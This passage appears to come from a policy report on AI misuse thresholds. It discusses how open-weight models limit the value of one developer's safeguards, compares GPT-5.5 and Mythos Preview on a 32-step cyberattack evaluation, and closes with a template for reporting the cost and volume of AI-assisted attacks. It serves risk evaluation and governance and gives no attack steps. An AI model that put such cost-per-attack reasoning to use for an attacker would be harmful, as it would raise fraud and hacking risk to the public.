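Open-weight models limit how much protection any one developer's safeguards can provide. One group that OpenAI banned had been researching how to automate its phishing with DeepSeek. If an attack costs $50 with a company's model and $60 with an open-weight one, even perfect safeguards at that company raise the attacker's cost by only $10. Most of the protection then has to come from banks, phone companies and online platforms. Developers of open-weight models have to apply the trigger before release, because they can't impose rate limits afterwards.

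Shared thresholds would help with models that companies control. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026. GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's High threshold, which led to new safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the 32-step attack but crossed no formal cyber threshold, because Anthropic had dropped the cyber category from its policy in February. Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway, but without a threshold, there was no stated commitment that outsiders could hold the company to.

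Wider frameworks could also draw staff and attention away from catastrophic risks. Koessler and colleagues suggest that risk thresholds may be especially justified where single events cause large-scale harm. This is a serious concern for human uplift studies, which can take months, and a developer that can run only one should probably study biological weapons before fraud. The concern is much smaller for recording costs and failures in hacking tests that evaluators already run. If volume triggers had their own responses, such as rate limits, fraud would also not have to compete with catastrophic risks in every release decision.

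### A template for reporting cost and volume

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Attack | Type, what counts as success, and which steps the test left out |
| Attacker | Skill, existing tools, and the step that currently limits them |
| Set-up | Model, date, token price, budget per run, and whether safeguards were on |
| Runs | Number of attempts, successes and refusals |
| Cost per success | Dollars and tokens, including failures, with a 95% confidence interval; labour and preparation listed separately |
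| Volume | Completed attacks per operator per day, human minutes per attack, and the limiting stage |
| Comparison | The same figures without AI and with the best older or open-weight model |
| Targets | Break-even value with and without the model, and how many people or systems lie between the two |
| Added harm | A range in dollars for a stated period, with injuries, fear and lost time listed separately |
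| Defence | Benefits to defenders, and how long these take to reach likely victims |
| Decision | The trigger, whether the estimated range reaches it, the response, and the date of the next test |
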